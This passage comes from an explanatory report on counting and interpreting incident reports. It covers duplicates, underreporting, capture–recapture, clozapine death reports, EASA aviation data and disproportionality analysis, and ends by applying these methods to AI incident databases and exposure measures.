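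Removing duplicates can also create false trends. EMA merged duplicates into 106,666 master reports in 2025, twice as many as in 2024, partly because it had adjusted its algorithm and worked through small groups of duplicates from Canadian data. An analyst who compared Canadian totals before and after the merging could mistake the drop in reports for a fall in adverse reactions.

Once duplicates have been correctly matched, a database still needs a rule for which report to keep. In the FAERS sample, reports in 94 of the 222 duplicate sets with a serious outcome differed on the outcome, for instance on whether the patient's life had been in danger. Keeping only the earliest report could lose the record of that danger. EMA instead creates or selects a master case and groups the duplicates under it.

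### Case numbers and privacy

A shared case number would remove much of this guesswork. The E2B format already has a field for a worldwide unique case number, which senders should leave unchanged when they pass a report on, but in practice the numbers are not reliable enough. Barrett and colleagues found that when one report cited another's number, the two were duplicates only about 76% of the time, partly because unrelated organisations use similar numbers. After they limited the search to numbers with a clear country prefix, they found only about 65,000 linked pairs in VigiBase.

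A case number also identifies a report and its copies, not a patient. If a patient and a doctor separately report the same rash, it may get two numbers. Linking the two reports requires details about the patient, which privacy rules restrict. VigiBase no longer contains patients' initials, which the older version of vigiMatch used. Even a human expert could not recognise some pairs as duplicates from the data in VigiBase, although national authorities had confirmed that they were.

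Differences between national privacy rules also make duplicates harder to find, because one country may send an exact age and another only an age group. EMA (2024) told companies that the EU's data protection supervisor had recommended a common policy on masking personal data after an audit in 2023. Under the resulting rules, senders should mask 13 fields and leave another 11 blank, according to EMA's *Considerations on the international transfer of personal (health) data in ICSRs/SUSARs* (2026). Senders must still supply any field that EMA needs to find duplicates, even if it could help identify someone.

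This seems a reasonable compromise, since removing every detail that might identify a patient would also make it impossible to tell patients apart. But national centres can see the full records, so it would be better for them to do much of the matching. They could look for duplicates before masking anything, then send the case numbers to the shared database without the patients' names. The shared database would still need record linkage to find cases that were reported separately in two countries.

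E2B has one field for other ID numbers for the same case and another for cases that are related but distinct. A clinic that reports ten infants with sore arms can use the second field to show that these are ten separate cases.

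## How much goes unreported

A database with no duplicates can still lack most of the events it is meant to record. How many are missing depends on the rule for what counts as an incident, because the same reports make up a different share of the qualifying events under each rule.

*Causes of death and mortality patterns in clozapine-treated patients* (Alonso-Garcia, Seabright and colleagues, 2026) covers 87 deaths over 17 years among patients in one English region who took clozapine, an antipsychotic for schizophrenia that other drugs have not helped. It classes 47 deaths as unexpected and unintentional, 29 as the expected end of a long illness and 11 as suicides. Suppose doctors had reported 30 of the unexpected deaths and none of the others. The reporting rate would be 34% if doctors were expected to report every death of a patient on the drug, and 64% if they were expected to report only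 the unexpected ones.

Underreporting has a clear meaning only for events that people must report. Voluntary aviation reports can concern anything that seems hazardous to the person reporting, according to Poralla's *Introduction to Occurrence Reporting* (2026). Nobody can list all the loose cables and confusing signs that a baggage loader might have mentioned, so the share that gets reported is undefined.

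### Events missed and events left unreported

The reporting share, d × s in the earlier formula, can be low because people do not recognise events (a low d) or because they do not report the ones they recognise (a low s). Suppose a drug harms 100 patients in each of two countries. Doctors in the first suspect the drug in 40 cases and report 10, while doctors in the second suspect it in 20 and report 10. Both countries have a reporting share of 10%, but a simpler reporting form would probably help more in the first, and better training in recognising drug harms in the second.

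If every country reports the same share of its incidents, the reported totals keep the same ratios as the true ones. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 reactions in one country and 500 in another, and each country reports 5% of them. The totals are 50 and 25, so the first country still has twice as many. If the second country raises its share to 20%, it will have 100 reports against 50 and seem twice as dangerous. Even a uniform share makes comparisons less reliable when it is low. At 1%, the totals would be about 10 and 5, and chance could easily reverse their order.

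The share that goes unreported can also differ between types of harm within one country. In *Clozapine pharmacovigilance in Croatia*, de Leon, Sagud and colleagues found that Croatia underreported some reactions to clozapine but reported suicide attempts very well. A single correction factor for all Croatian reports would therefore be wrong for both.

### Checking reports against a registry

The most direct way to estimate the share of qualifying events that get reported is to identify those events independently and look for each one in the reporting database. If a registry lists 100 cases and 12 of them are in the database, the estimated share is 12%. Analysts have to match individual cases rather than compare totals. If the database contains 40 reports but only 12 concern patients in the registry, dividing 40 by 100 would wrongly give 40%.

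Alonso-Garcia and colleagues did not check how many of the 87 deaths they studied had been reported to a drug safety database, but their search shows how much work such a check needs. They used the clozapine clinic's records, two manufacturers' registries and electronic medical records, and went back to paper notes and coroners' reports for some older cases. They probably missed few deaths, because one health service trust provides all specialist mental health care for the region's million or so residents. But they could not establish a definite cause for 12 of the 87, so it would be unclear whether those 12 qualified under a rule that covers only deaths the drug may have caused.

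The method assumes that the registry and the database use the same threshold and that analysts can link records between the two. The registry can be incomplete, as long as the cases it found are as likely to appear in the database as those it missed. If both sources overlook patients who die at home, the estimated share of cases reported will be too high. The estimate is useless if the registry automatically sends its cases to the database, because nearly all of them will match.

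### Capture–recapture

Two incomplete sources can be enough if neither influences the other. Biologists use this idea to count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark some, release them, and later see what fraction of a second catch carries a mark. For incident reports, the estimated total is:

T = A × B / C

A is the number of events in the first source, B the number in the second, C the number in both, and T the total number of events. The fraction of the second source's events that also appear in the first, C / B, should equal the fraction of all events that appear in the first, A / T.

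Suppose doctors report 60 drug reactions to the national centre, and a search of hospital records finds 80, 24 of which the doctors also reported. The estimated total is 60 × 80 / 24, or 200. The two sources contain 116 different cases between them, so about 84 are missing from both, and the national centre received an estimated 30% of all cases (60 / 200). With numbers this small, the uncertainty from chance alone gives a range of roughly 150 to 245 for the total.

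A larger problem is that the two sources may depend on each other. In the next table, the true total stays at 200 and only the overlap changes.

| Relation between the sources | Cases in both | Estimated total | Estimated reporting share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24 | 200 | 30% |
| A hospital record prompts the doctor to report | 40 | 120 | 50% |
| Doctors don't report what the hospital has already recorded | 12 | 400 | 15% |

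Positive dependence makes the reporting share look too high, and negative dependence makes it look too low. Positive dependence can arise even if contributors to each source don't know about the other, because severe cases are more likely to end up in both. Suppose 50 of the 200 cases are severe, and each source independently captures 80% of those but only 20% of the 150 mild ones. Each source then has 70 cases, with 38 in common, and the formula gives about 129 instead of 200. Estimating severe and mild cases separately gives the correct totals of 50 and 150, so analysts can remove this kind of dependence if the reports record severity.

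Errors in record linkage also distort the estimate. If the software misses a quarter of the 24 matches in the first example, the estimated total rises from 200 to 267.

The formula also cannot estimate events that had no chance of entering either source. Suppose the drug harmed 1,000 patients, but doctors recognised only 200 cases, and both sources include only recognised cases. The estimate of 200 is then right for recognised cases, and the 30% estimates s, the share of recognised cases that were reported. The share of all cases that were reported, d × s, is only 20% × 30% = 6%.

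VigiBase and the American database FAERS are poorly suited to this method because much of their overlap consists of reports passed from one system to the other, and a patient outside the United States is much less likely to appear in FAERS. The totals and overlap given earlier would give an estimate of about 72 million, which therefore means very little.

### Deaths as a yardstick

Deaths are harder to hide than minor injuries. If a machine kills a factory worker, police, relatives and insurers will usually hear of it, but a manager may keep a cut hand quiet. A low ratio of reported minor accidents to deaths can therefore reveal that minor accidents are underreported.

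In an invented example, two countries each record 20 deaths at work in a year. The first also records 8,000 minor injuries, or 400 per death, and the second records 1,000, or 50 per death. If both countries report every death and truly have the same number of minor injuries per death, the share of minor injuries that gets reported in the second country is an eighth (50/400) of the share in the first. This comparison gives only the ratio of the two shares. It also fails if the second country has more mines and fewer offices, since accidents in mines may be more likely to kill.

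For clozapine, international reports of pneumonia can be compared with a national registry. De las Cuevas, Sanz and de Leon (2024), in *Pharmacovigilance in Action*, review a VigiBase study in which, on average, 45% of reported pneumonia cases in clozapine patients were fatal. In a Finnish registry, 408 of 2,659 clozapine patients had pneumonia at least once, and 24 of those 408 (about 6%) died of it, according to de Leon, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Informing Your Future Clozapine Patients of the Mortality Risk*. That is 16 non-fatal cases per death, compared with about 1.2 in VigiBase. If the Finnish ratio holds elsewhere, a non-fatal case is about 8% as likely to be reported as a fatal one.

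The 8% is rough, because the registry counts patients while VigiBase counts reports, and the two may include illnesses of different severity, but the gap is too large to dismiss. De las Cuevas and colleagues note that the drug's package inserts do not mention pneumonia as a significant cause of death, so a doctor who treats a mild case may never think of clozapine. Only 5% of reported cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart that doctors know clozapine can cause, were fatal. Doctors probably report the milder cases because they are looking for them.

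*Global Reporting Patterns of Suspected Adverse Drug Reactions* (Dhakal, 2025) compares countries grouped by a human development index that covers health, education and income, adjusted for inequality. The figures cover VigiBase reports from 2010 to 2022, excluding those on COVID-19 vaccines. The last column is calculated from the percentages.

| Human development | Reports that were fatal | Non-fatal reports per fatal one |
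|---|---|---|
| Medium | 1.48% | 67 |
| High | 3.54% | 27 |
| Very high | 5.25% | 18 |

The assumption that deaths are hard to hide is probably wrong for reactions to medicines. Everyone notices a death, but connecting it with a medicine takes a doctor who suspects the link and perhaps a post-mortem examination, so less developed countries may be missing an even larger share of fatal reactions than of minor ones. If the assumption were right, the table would imply that the most developed countries are the worst at reporting minor reactions, which is hard to believe because Dhakal also found that reports per inhabitant rise with human development.

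The reports also come from different people and concern different drugs. Lawyers sent 2.7% of the reports from the most developed countries and hardly any elsewhere, and people rarely hire a lawyer over a mild reaction. Reports from less developed countries more often concerned treatments for infectious diseases, while those from the most developed countries more often concerned opioids and drugs that suppress the immune system. The measure works better for factories and aircraft, where the cause of death is usually clear.

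### Clozapine deaths in Britain and elsewhere

Clozapine reports also show one of the most extreme differences between neighbouring countries in VigiBase. A 2021 article found that the United Kingdom accounted for more than 90% of Europe's reports of deaths among patients on the drug. *Revealing the reporting disparity* investigated why, using all reports from clozapine's introduction to the end of 2022. It compared the UK with Germany, Denmark, France, Finland, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

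The UK supplied 29% of the world's fatal reports, Germany 2%, and each of the other countries less than 1%. The researchers then corrected for population and clozapine prescriptions in nine of the countries, leaving out Ireland and Switzerland. If the corrections are right, these countries reported between 1% and 10% of the UK number. (The study's wording is that they "underreported only 1-10 %", but Germany's uncorrected total is already just 7% of Britain's, so the percentages must refer to what they did report.)

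The study gives two possible explanations. Either the other countries report a smaller share of their deaths, or British patients really are more likely to die. The second would require British patients to die at 10 to 100 times the rate of patients in the other countries. In the English region that Alonso-Garcia and colleagues studied, about 410 patients were on clozapine at any one time and 87 died in 17 years, a death rate of about 1.25% a year. If that rate is typical of Britain, the rate in the other countries would have to be between 0.0125% and 0.125%. But suicide alone killed 0.16% of the English patients a year, so deaths from all causes in the other countries would have to be rarer than suicides in this region.

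Danish records support this. *Clozapine and mortality* (van der Zalm, Foldager and colleagues, 2020) followed 22,110 people from their first diagnosis of a psychotic disorder and counted 3,612 deaths in 195,461 person-years, or about 1.8% a year. This group includes people on other drugs or none, but the study found no significant difference in overall mortality between patients then taking clozapine and those taking other antipsychotics. A Danish death rate of 0.1% on clozapine would have stood out in that comparison, so higher British mortality can explain at most a small part of the gap.

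Clozapine can cause a dangerous loss of white blood cells, so British patients must have regular blood tests through approved monitoring systems, and manufacturers keep registries of patients. De Leon and colleagues found that four countries with such registries (the United States, the UK, Canada and Australia) supplied 93% of the world's reports of deaths among clozapine patients. An earlier analysis, *Adverse drug reactions and their fatal outcomes in clozapine patients in VigiBase*, put their share at 83%. De Leon and colleagues concluded that other countries underreport these deaths, but a difference in reporting thresholds probably explains part of the gap.

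A registry that follows patients will record deaths that no doctor would blame on the drug. The fatal reports in VigiBase include 436 adults with lung cancer and 617 who died by suicide, although clozapine appears to reduce the risk of suicide. The British total of roughly 6,700 deaths, or about 200 a year since the drug's introduction, also looks too large to consist only of suspected reactions. If the English region is typical, about 340 clozapine patients now die in the UK each year from any cause, so the reports may well cover more than half of all deaths among them.

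Suppose 100 patients on clozapine die in each of two countries, and a doctor could reasonably suspect the drug in 20 of the cases. The first country's registries report 90 of the 100 deaths. Doctors in the second report only suspected reactions, and report 8 of the 20. The second country's total is 9% of the first's, but it reports 40% of the deaths its own rule covers. Different reporting rules could therefore explain much of the gap for countries near 10% of the UK number. In a country at 1%, doctors would be reporting about one of the 20, which is severe underreporting under either rule.

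How much each explanation contributes cannot be determined from the causes of death in the reports. The most common entry was "death", in 46% of fatal reports worldwide and 33% of British ones, followed by pneumonia, at 8% and 12%. A better test would use registers like Denmark's, which link prescriptions to causes of death. Researchers could identify the clozapine patients who died of pneumonia or myocarditis and check how many of those deaths were reported to VigiBase.

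### Whether more aviation reports mean a better safety culture

European aviation has the opposite problem, since reports are plentiful and EASA wants more of them. EASA's *Annual Safety Review 2025* (2025) gives these report frequencies for the 27 EU countries, Norway and Switzerland:

| Year | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
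| Reports per 1,000 airport movements | 15 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 30 | 34 | 32 | 34 | 35 |

EASA's view that a higher frequency reflects a better safety culture does not apply to accidents and serious incidents, where a higher frequency is worse. If EASA is right, the share of occurrences that get reported more than doubled between 2016 and 2024. Since that share cannot exceed 100% in 2024, it would have been at most 43% (15/35) in 2016.

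Better reporting can explain the whole increase only if the true rate of events has not risen, the threshold has stayed the same in practice, and the number of reports per event has been steady. The last condition is doubtful. When two organisations report the same event, EASA counts two reports. If an airport starts to report bird strikes that only the airline used to report, the frequency rises without any more events coming to light. Reports from airport operators have more than doubled since 2019.

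The frequency is also hard to interpret because reports can come from anywhere in civil aviation, while the movements they are divided by are flights under instrument rules, mainly at large airports. More reports from private pilots at small airfields would raise the frequency even though those pilots' flights are not counted.

The jump from 20 to 30 in 2020 is suspicious too, since a safety culture is unlikely to improve by half in one year. Traffic collapsed during the pandemic, and reports fell less, perhaps because some hazards, such as faults in parked aircraft, do not depend on the number of flights. But this cannot fully explain why the frequency had not come back down by 2024, when traffic was back to 91% of its 2019 level.

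The trend in reports from air traffic control organisations does not fit easily with EASA's interpretation of rising report numbers as a good sign. These reports fell in 2023 and 2024, and in 2024 they were 4% below their 2019 level, while those from airlines had almost doubled. EASA notes the decline but does not call it a worsening of safety culture, though on its own interpretation the fall should at least count as a warning. Part of the change may also come from better coding, since fewer reports now omit the type of organisation that sent them.

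Accidents are an obvious check because airlines can hardly hide them. For scheduled flights by larger aircraft in a wider group of 55 states, ICAO's *EUR 2024 Annual Safety Report* gives 1.42 accidents per million departures in 2023 and 2.46 in 2024. ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* gives 2.70 for 2025. Reports per movement barely changed between 2023 and 2024 even though the accident rate rose, so they are not a good measure of danger from year to year. But the accident figures do not refute EASA, because there were only 22 accidents in 2024 and 25 in 2025, and a few chance events can change the rate considerably.

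The severity of the reported events would be more informative. If crews have become more willing to report, most of the extra reports should concern small faults, but if flying has become more dangerous, serious events should rise as well. Since January 2023, authorities have had to give each occurrence a European risk score, but only 46% of the records from 2023 and 2024 have one. Another 13% are "pending", almost all from one member state. About one in five accidents and serious incidents with a score is rated low risk, so the scores are not yet reliable enough for this purpose.

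Surveys can show whether staff feel able to report. A 2026 EASA study, described in Aviation Today's *EASA Report Exposes Safety Reporting Divide And Rising Aircrew Fatigue Concerns*, combined surveys with occurrence reports and other data. Traditional network airlines had more fatigue reports than low-cost airlines, but the survey answers suggested that the difference might reflect how staff saw their employer's attitude to reporting rather than how tired they were.

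Flight recorders provide the strongest test of how much goes unreported, because they register events whether or not anyone reports them. EASA's Data4Safety programme, which combines several kinds of aviation data, has developed algorithms that find unstable approaches, in which, for example, an aircraft comes in to land too fast or too high. Suppose the recorders show 1,000 unstable approaches in a year and crews report 200 of them. The next year crews report 300. If the recorders again show 1,000, the share reported has risen from 20% to 30%. If they show 1,500, the share is still 20% and the number of unstable approaches has risen by half.

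## What can be inferred when the unreported share is unknown

Most incident databases have no independent record to check against, such as flight recorder data, so nobody knows what share of events people report. Analysts can still use disproportionality analysis, which compares the mix of harms reported for different products and needs no exposure figures. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and drug safety organisations began using it for routine screening in the late 1990s, as Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues (2025) recount in *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis*.

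### From a two-by-two table to an expected count

In a hypothetical national database of 100,000 reports, 2,000 concern drug X, 500 describe rhabdomyolysis (a breakdown of muscle tissue), and 40 do both.

| | Rhabdomyolysis | Other reactions only | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 40 | 1,960 | 2,000 |
| Other drugs | 460 | 97,540 | 98,000 |
| Total | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |

Drug X appears in 2% of all reports. If it had no special connection with rhabdomyolysis, it should also appear in about 2% of the 500 rhabdomyolysis reports, which is 10. The expected count, E, is therefore:

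E = (reports on the drug × reports of the reaction) / all reports

Uppsala Monitoring Centre compares E with the observed count, O, using a measure called the Information Component (IC). Sandberg, Taavola and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Factor Considerations in Statistical Signal Detection*, give the formula:

IC = log₂((O + 0.5) / (E + 0.5))

For drug X, the IC is log₂(40.5 / 10.5), or about 1.95. An IC of zero means there are as many reports as expected, and the ratio doubles with each extra point.

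The added halves pull the IC toward zero when the counts are small. One report where 0.1 were expected and 40 where 4 were expected are both tenfold excesses, but the IC is 1.3 in the first case and 3.2 in the second. Analysts also calculate a 95% credibility interval, the range of IC values compatible with the data, and normally flag a pair only if the whole interval is above zero.

Several other statistics use the same table. *Comparison of Statistical Signal Detection Methods Within and Across Spontaneous Reporting Databases* (Candore, Juhlin and colleagues, 2015) tested 15 algorithms, based on five of these statistics, in seven databases. The choice of statistic made little difference to how well an algorithm could perform, but the threshold for flagging a pair mattered a great deal.

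### When underreporting cancels out

The algebra is easiest with the reporting odds ratio, which for drug X is (40 / 1,960) / (460 / 97,540), or about 4.3. Van der Heijden, van Puijenbroek and colleagues (2002), in *On the assessment of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting systems*, divided underreporting into four factors. One applies to the whole database (c), one to the drug (g), one to the reaction (h) and one only to this drug and this reaction together (w). If A, B, C and D are the true numbers of events, the expected numbers of reports are:

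| | The reaction | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | c × g × h × w × A | c × g × B |
| Other drugs | c × h × C | c × D |

The odds ratio in the reports is then:

(cghwA × cD) / (cgB × chC) = w × (AD / BC)

The factors c, g and h cancel, and w remains. (Van der Heijden and colleagues spread the pair effect over all four cells, so it appears in their formula to the fourth power, but the conclusion is the same.)

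A country's general reluctance to report therefore does not bias the odds ratio. Extra attention to a new drug does not bias it either, if reports of all the drug's reactions rise in the same proportion. The same is true if people report allergic deaths more often than upset stomachs, provided they do so to the same extent for every drug.

Hair loss is a case where w matters. Chemotherapy often causes it, but doctors and patients accept it as part of treatment and rarely report it. Terbinafine, an antifungal drug that people often take for unsightly nails, seldom causes hair loss, yet the Dutch reporting centre received relatively many reports of it. If people report a drug and reaction pair three times as readily as their reporting habits for the drug and for the reaction would suggest, the odds ratio triples, and a drug that does not cause the reaction will appear to be linked to it.

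The IC behaves in much the same way. The factor c cancels from O/E, but g and h cancel only approximately because the expected count includes the drug's own reports. Even when underreporting causes no bias, it can hide a link. If people in the invented country reported a tenth as much, there would be 4 reports of rhabdomyolysis with drug X, compared with 1 expected. The odds ratio would still be 4.3, but the IC would fall to 1.6 and its interval would include zero, so analysts would not flag the pair.

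A comparison can sometimes remove even w. In Dutch reports on patients over 50, the odds ratio for diuretics and signs of heart failure was 1.29 among patients not taking anti-inflammatory painkillers and 3.04 among those taking them. Doctors use diuretics to treat heart failure, so neither figure shows that diuretics cause it. But any tendency to report diuretics with heart failure should affect both figures equally, so their ratio, about 2.4, is better evidence that the painkillers interfere with the diuretics. This reasoning fails if doctors are more likely to report the interaction because they know about it.

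### How the method has failed in VigiBase

Fusaroli and colleagues used 39.9 million VigiBase reports to show how publicity can inflate report counts. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, with 0.03 expected. In 1999 there were 42 reports, with 0.4 expected, giving an IC of about 5.6. The vaccine had not changed, but a fraudulent 1998 paper, which the journal later retracted, had claimed a link, and the publicity led people to report autism after vaccination. In the algebra, w rose sharply while the true number of events caused by the vaccine stayed at zero. The credibility interval does not correct for this because it accounts only for chance.

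Reports about one drug can also hide the effect of another. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are a well-known cause of rhabdomyolysis (muscle breakdown) and now account for 43% of its reports in VigiBase. These reports made the reaction seem common across all drugs. That raised the number of reports expected for venlafaxine, an antidepressant, and made any excess harder to detect.

| Reports of rhabdomyolysis with venlafaxine | Observed | Expected |
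|---|---|---|
| By 2003, all reports | 15 | 23 |
| By 2003, without the statin cases | 14 | 6 |
| By 2010, all reports | 81 | 23 |

The ordinary analysis flagged the pair only in 2010, seven years later than an analysis without the statin cases would have. This failure, called masking, would happen even if doctors reported every case, because the comparison group contains drugs that cause the reaction.

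Lawsuits can produce large clusters of similar reports. VigiBase had 886 reports of anhedonia, the loss of the ability to feel pleasure, with the cancer drug docetaxel, against 101 expected. About 95% of them listed the same seven complaints, a combination that occurred only six other times in the database. Fusaroli and colleagues think a single court case probably produced them. Without these reports, 67 remained, against 97 expected.

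A drug may also appear with a harm in reports because of the illness it treats. Diabetes, for example, raises the risk of stroke. Insulin appeared with strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel in 167 reports, when 114 were expected. Among reports that gave diabetes as a reason for treatment, the two appeared together in 81, when 166 were expected.

Finding no excess of reports doesn't rule out a side effect either. The asthma drug montelukast has 31 reports of abnormal sensitivity to light, slightly fewer than the 37 expected. Uppsala Monitoring Centre nevertheless identified a signal in 2009 from 16 cases in eight countries. In four of those cases the reaction cleared up when the patient stopped the drug. In two of the four it returned when the patient took the drug again, which is better evidence that the drug caused it than a high IC would have been.

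### Comparing within countries before pooling

Analysts can deal with some national differences by calculating the expected count separately for each country and then adding up the results. Sandberg and colleagues use this method to combine subgroups of reports. It removes the false link in the earlier example of drug X and heart attacks:

| | Reports on drug X | Heart attack reports | All reports | Expected | Observed |
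|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicion-only country | 100 | 200 | 10,000 | 2 | 2 |
| Any-event country | 900 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 90 |
| Sum of the two results | | | | 92 | 92 |
| Both countries merged first | 1,000 | 1,200 | 20,000 | 60 | 92 |

Merging the reports first gives an IC of 0.6. Calculating observed and expected counts for each country and then adding them gives an IC of zero, because each country's general reporting habits cancel within its own table. Differences in w between countries remain, so a scandal in one large country can still dominate the combined result. Analysts should check each country's observed and expected counts as well as the sums.

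The main drawback of analysing countries separately is that the numbers become small. Suppose ten countries have 1,000 reports each, and in each country 10 reports mention a certain drug and 10 mention a certain reaction. If the two were unrelated, the expected number of reports mentioning both would be 0.1 per country. If the drug multiplies reports of the reaction by five, countries will average half a report each, and even a country with two would not pass the usual test. Together, the ten countries would have about 5 such reports against 1 expected, which is enough to flag the pair. Pooling therefore restores much of the ability to detect a link, provided that the link is similar across countries.

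*Disproportionality Analysis for Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection in Small Databases or Subsets* (2020) tested how small a database can be before false alarms become a problem. The researchers rearranged VigiBase data to break every real link between drugs and reactions, then counted the pairs that the method still flagged. In each of the 110 countries with enough data, the rearranged data produced fewer than 15 flags for every 100 in the original data. The researchers recommend at least 500 reports for a national database and 5,000 for other subsets. These minimums limit false alarms, but the researchers expected small databases to miss many real links.

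A different problem arises when one product dominates a database, because O/E for a product with a share q of all reports cannot exceed 1/q, even when every report of a reaction mentions that product. According to Panajotovikj and Mestres, COVID-19 vaccines appear in 57.8% of reports in VAERS, the American vaccine database, so the ratio for these vaccines as a group cannot exceed 1.73 there. In VigiBase, where their share is 13.9%, it can reach about 7.2. Pooling countries with different vaccination campaigns can therefore reveal a link that would be missed in one country's data.

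Testing many subgroups also produces more chance findings. Sandberg and colleagues used wider credibility intervals than usual when they searched 15.4 million VigiBase reports for patient groups at special risk, by age, sex, country and other characteristics. Staff assessed 354 of the resulting flags, examined 19 in depth and told national centres about seven. Only one of the seven, palpitations among Asian patients taking the diabetes drug glibenclamide, concerned a particular part of the world.

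### What a high score means

Disproportionality analysis is useful for deciding which case reports doctors should read first. It cannot estimate how often a drug causes harm, because it uses data only on people who had an adverse event. Suppose drug P harms 100 of every million users and drug Q harms 1,000, and a tenth of the harm from each is liver damage. If people report both drugs in the same way, the drugs will have the same odds ratio for liver damage, although Q causes it ten times as often. A drug can also have a high odds ratio for liver damage mainly because it causes few other kinds of harm.

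Scores cannot be used to rank countries either. The same pair may have an IC of 2 in one country and 1 in another because news coverage differs, or because the drugs on sale, and therefore available for comparison, differ. The share of pairs flagged in each database is no better for ranking. Panajotovikj and Mestres attribute differences in that share partly to reporting culture, product mix and report quality.

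Other data are needed to determine whether a link flagged in incident reports is real. Early analyses found more reports than expected of amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease, among people taking statins. An FDA investigation and later epidemiological studies found no increased risk, as *Exploring the complexities of disproportionality analysis in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes.

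### Testing AI incident counts against car collisions

In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (April 2026), Abraham, Chen and colleagues tried to correct the counts of AI incidents, using methods that health agencies use to follow outbreaks when case counts are incomplete. Their data come from the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection based on media reports, which held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports in October 2025.

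The model corrects for the delay between an incident and its report, then adjusts for exposure and uses Google search trends to remove increases caused by public attention. Statistical software looks for lasting shifts in the result, and a set of rules assigns each month to one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The adjustment for attention could remove a real increase, since people may search for deepfakes more often because deepfakes are doing more harm.

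Self-driving cars are one of the few cases where such a model can be checked. California requires companies that test them on public roads to report collisions within ten days and mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared these collision reports with the database's 75 self-driving car incidents from 2014 to early 2025.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Correlation between monthly counts | 0.12 |
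| Best correlation after shifting one series by up to six months | 0.20, not statistically significant |
| Months that both series put in the same phase | 15.3%, against 9.7% expected by chance |
| Lasting shifts | 3 in the incident database, 5 in the official data, 2 in common |

Some of the disagreement was unavoidable because the incident database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months compared, while the official data had collisions in every month. But the two series agreed in only about a third of the other 39 months. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months.) The incident database also includes crashes outside California, which may explain part of the mismatch. Even so, the result is strong evidence against using news-based counts to track the risk from self-driving cars.

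Dividing by miles driven did not solve the problem. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of incidents stayed roughly flat while incidents per million miles fell. The paper attributes this pattern to growing use of the cars rather than worsening safety, but the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27). Journalists may also have lost interest in minor crashes as the cars became familiar.

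Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts should decide on the phase, using the model as one aid. To demonstrate this, they used the incident reports to identify three turning points in California: Waymo's first incident in 2016, Cruise's expansion in 2022 and Cruise's exit after an accident in 2023. This is a plausible account of when exposure changed, but the researchers already knew the history of the industry. A better test would be to give incident reports to experts who had not seen the official figures and compare their judgements with those figures.

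### Deepfakes without an official count

There are no official figures on deepfakes to check against. The paper analyses 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. To estimate exposure, it counts stars for eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a software-sharing site where users give stars to projects they like. The weight of each star halves every 24 months. Raw counts stayed near zero until 2023, but the adjusted series rose in March 2022 and remained higher for the next 43 months.

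The shift remained when the researchers changed the model's settings, including how quickly stars lose value. But these checks do not show whether stars are a good measure of exposure. One person may star a tool and never use it, while another makes thousands of videos with a commercial service that is not on GitHub. If incidents and stars both double while actual use quadruples, the adjusted rate stays flat even though the true number of incidents per use has halved.

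The researchers also used judgement to label the new phase. They chose "endemic and unmitigated" instead of "endemic and mitigated", the label that followed from the paper's six-phase rules, because nobody had shown that any measure reduced the underlying risk. They acknowledge that without an exposure figure from mandatory reporting, the phases describe reporting rather than risk per use. Incidents collected from news reports can still prove that a type of harm has happened and give investigators cases to study.

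### Disproportionality analysis for AI

Disproportionality analysis does not need exposure figures, so it may seem well suited to AI. In an invented database of 1,200 incidents, 60 involve a certain chatbot, 40 involve self-harm and 10 involve both. The expected count of incidents involving both is 2, and the IC is about 2.1. This would be a good reason to read the ten cases closely.

A larger number of reported deaths involving one chatbot would be weak evidence that it is more dangerous than its rivals. Journalists who have covered one such death may look for others involving the same product, as people looked for cases of autism after MMR vaccination. Lonely or distressed people may also prefer that chatbot, which would link it to deaths it didn't cause, just as insulin is linked to stroke because diabetes raises the risk of stroke. Comparing it with other chatbots used for companionship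 would help account for differences between users, but not for journalists' focus on one product.

The AI Incident Database is also small for this purpose. Its 1,200 incidents are far below the 5,000 reports recommended for subsets of VigiBase that do not come from a single country. Its 5,300 media reports exceed that number, but they average more than four per incident, so counting them separately would count the same incidents repeatedly, as happened with docetaxel. The recommended minimum may not suit AI anyway, because Candore and colleagues found that how well a method performs depends on the database.

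### What to divide AI incidents by

To calculate a report frequency for AI, analysts need exposure figures that match the way each type of system can cause harm. Some plausible choices are:

| Type of system | Exposure | Useful breakdown |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Miles driven | Road type, human supervision |
| Chatbot | Conversations and active users | Age group, subject |
| AI agent | Tasks attempted | What the agent has permission to do |
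| System that assesses people | Decisions | Type of decision, group affected |
| Image or voice generator | Items generated | Whether they imitate a real person |

The choice of unit can reverse a comparison. Suppose chatbot R has 10 million users who each have 100 conversations a year, and people report 50 incidents. Chatbot S has 2 million users who each have 1,000 conversations, and people report 40. R has 5 reports per million users and S has 20, so S looks worse. But R has 50 reports per billion conversations and S has 20, so R looks worse. Users are the better unit for a harm that builds up over months, such as emotional dependence, while conversations are better for a harm that a single bad answer can cause.

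Exposure must also be measured for the same country, period and system version as the incidents. A worldwide count of conversations cannot be used to compare France with Japan, and a yearly total cannot show whether an update in June made a chatbot safer. For models that anyone can download and run, it may be impossible to count uses, and download counts would have much the same weakness as GitHub stars.

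Incident reports give only a minimum for the true rate of incidents, even when exposure is known exactly. If people have reported 200 separate, confirmed incidents in 100 million conversations, the rate is at least 2 per million, but it could be far higher. The provider could estimate the true rate by reviewing a random sample of conversations. If reviewers examined 300,000 and found 30 qualifying incidents, the estimated rate would be 100 per million, and people would have reported about 2% of incidents. This works only for harms that reviewers can recognise in the conversation. They could identify instructions for taking a dangerous dose of a drug, for example, but would rarely be able to tell whether the user took it.

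## How AI laws and databases define an incident

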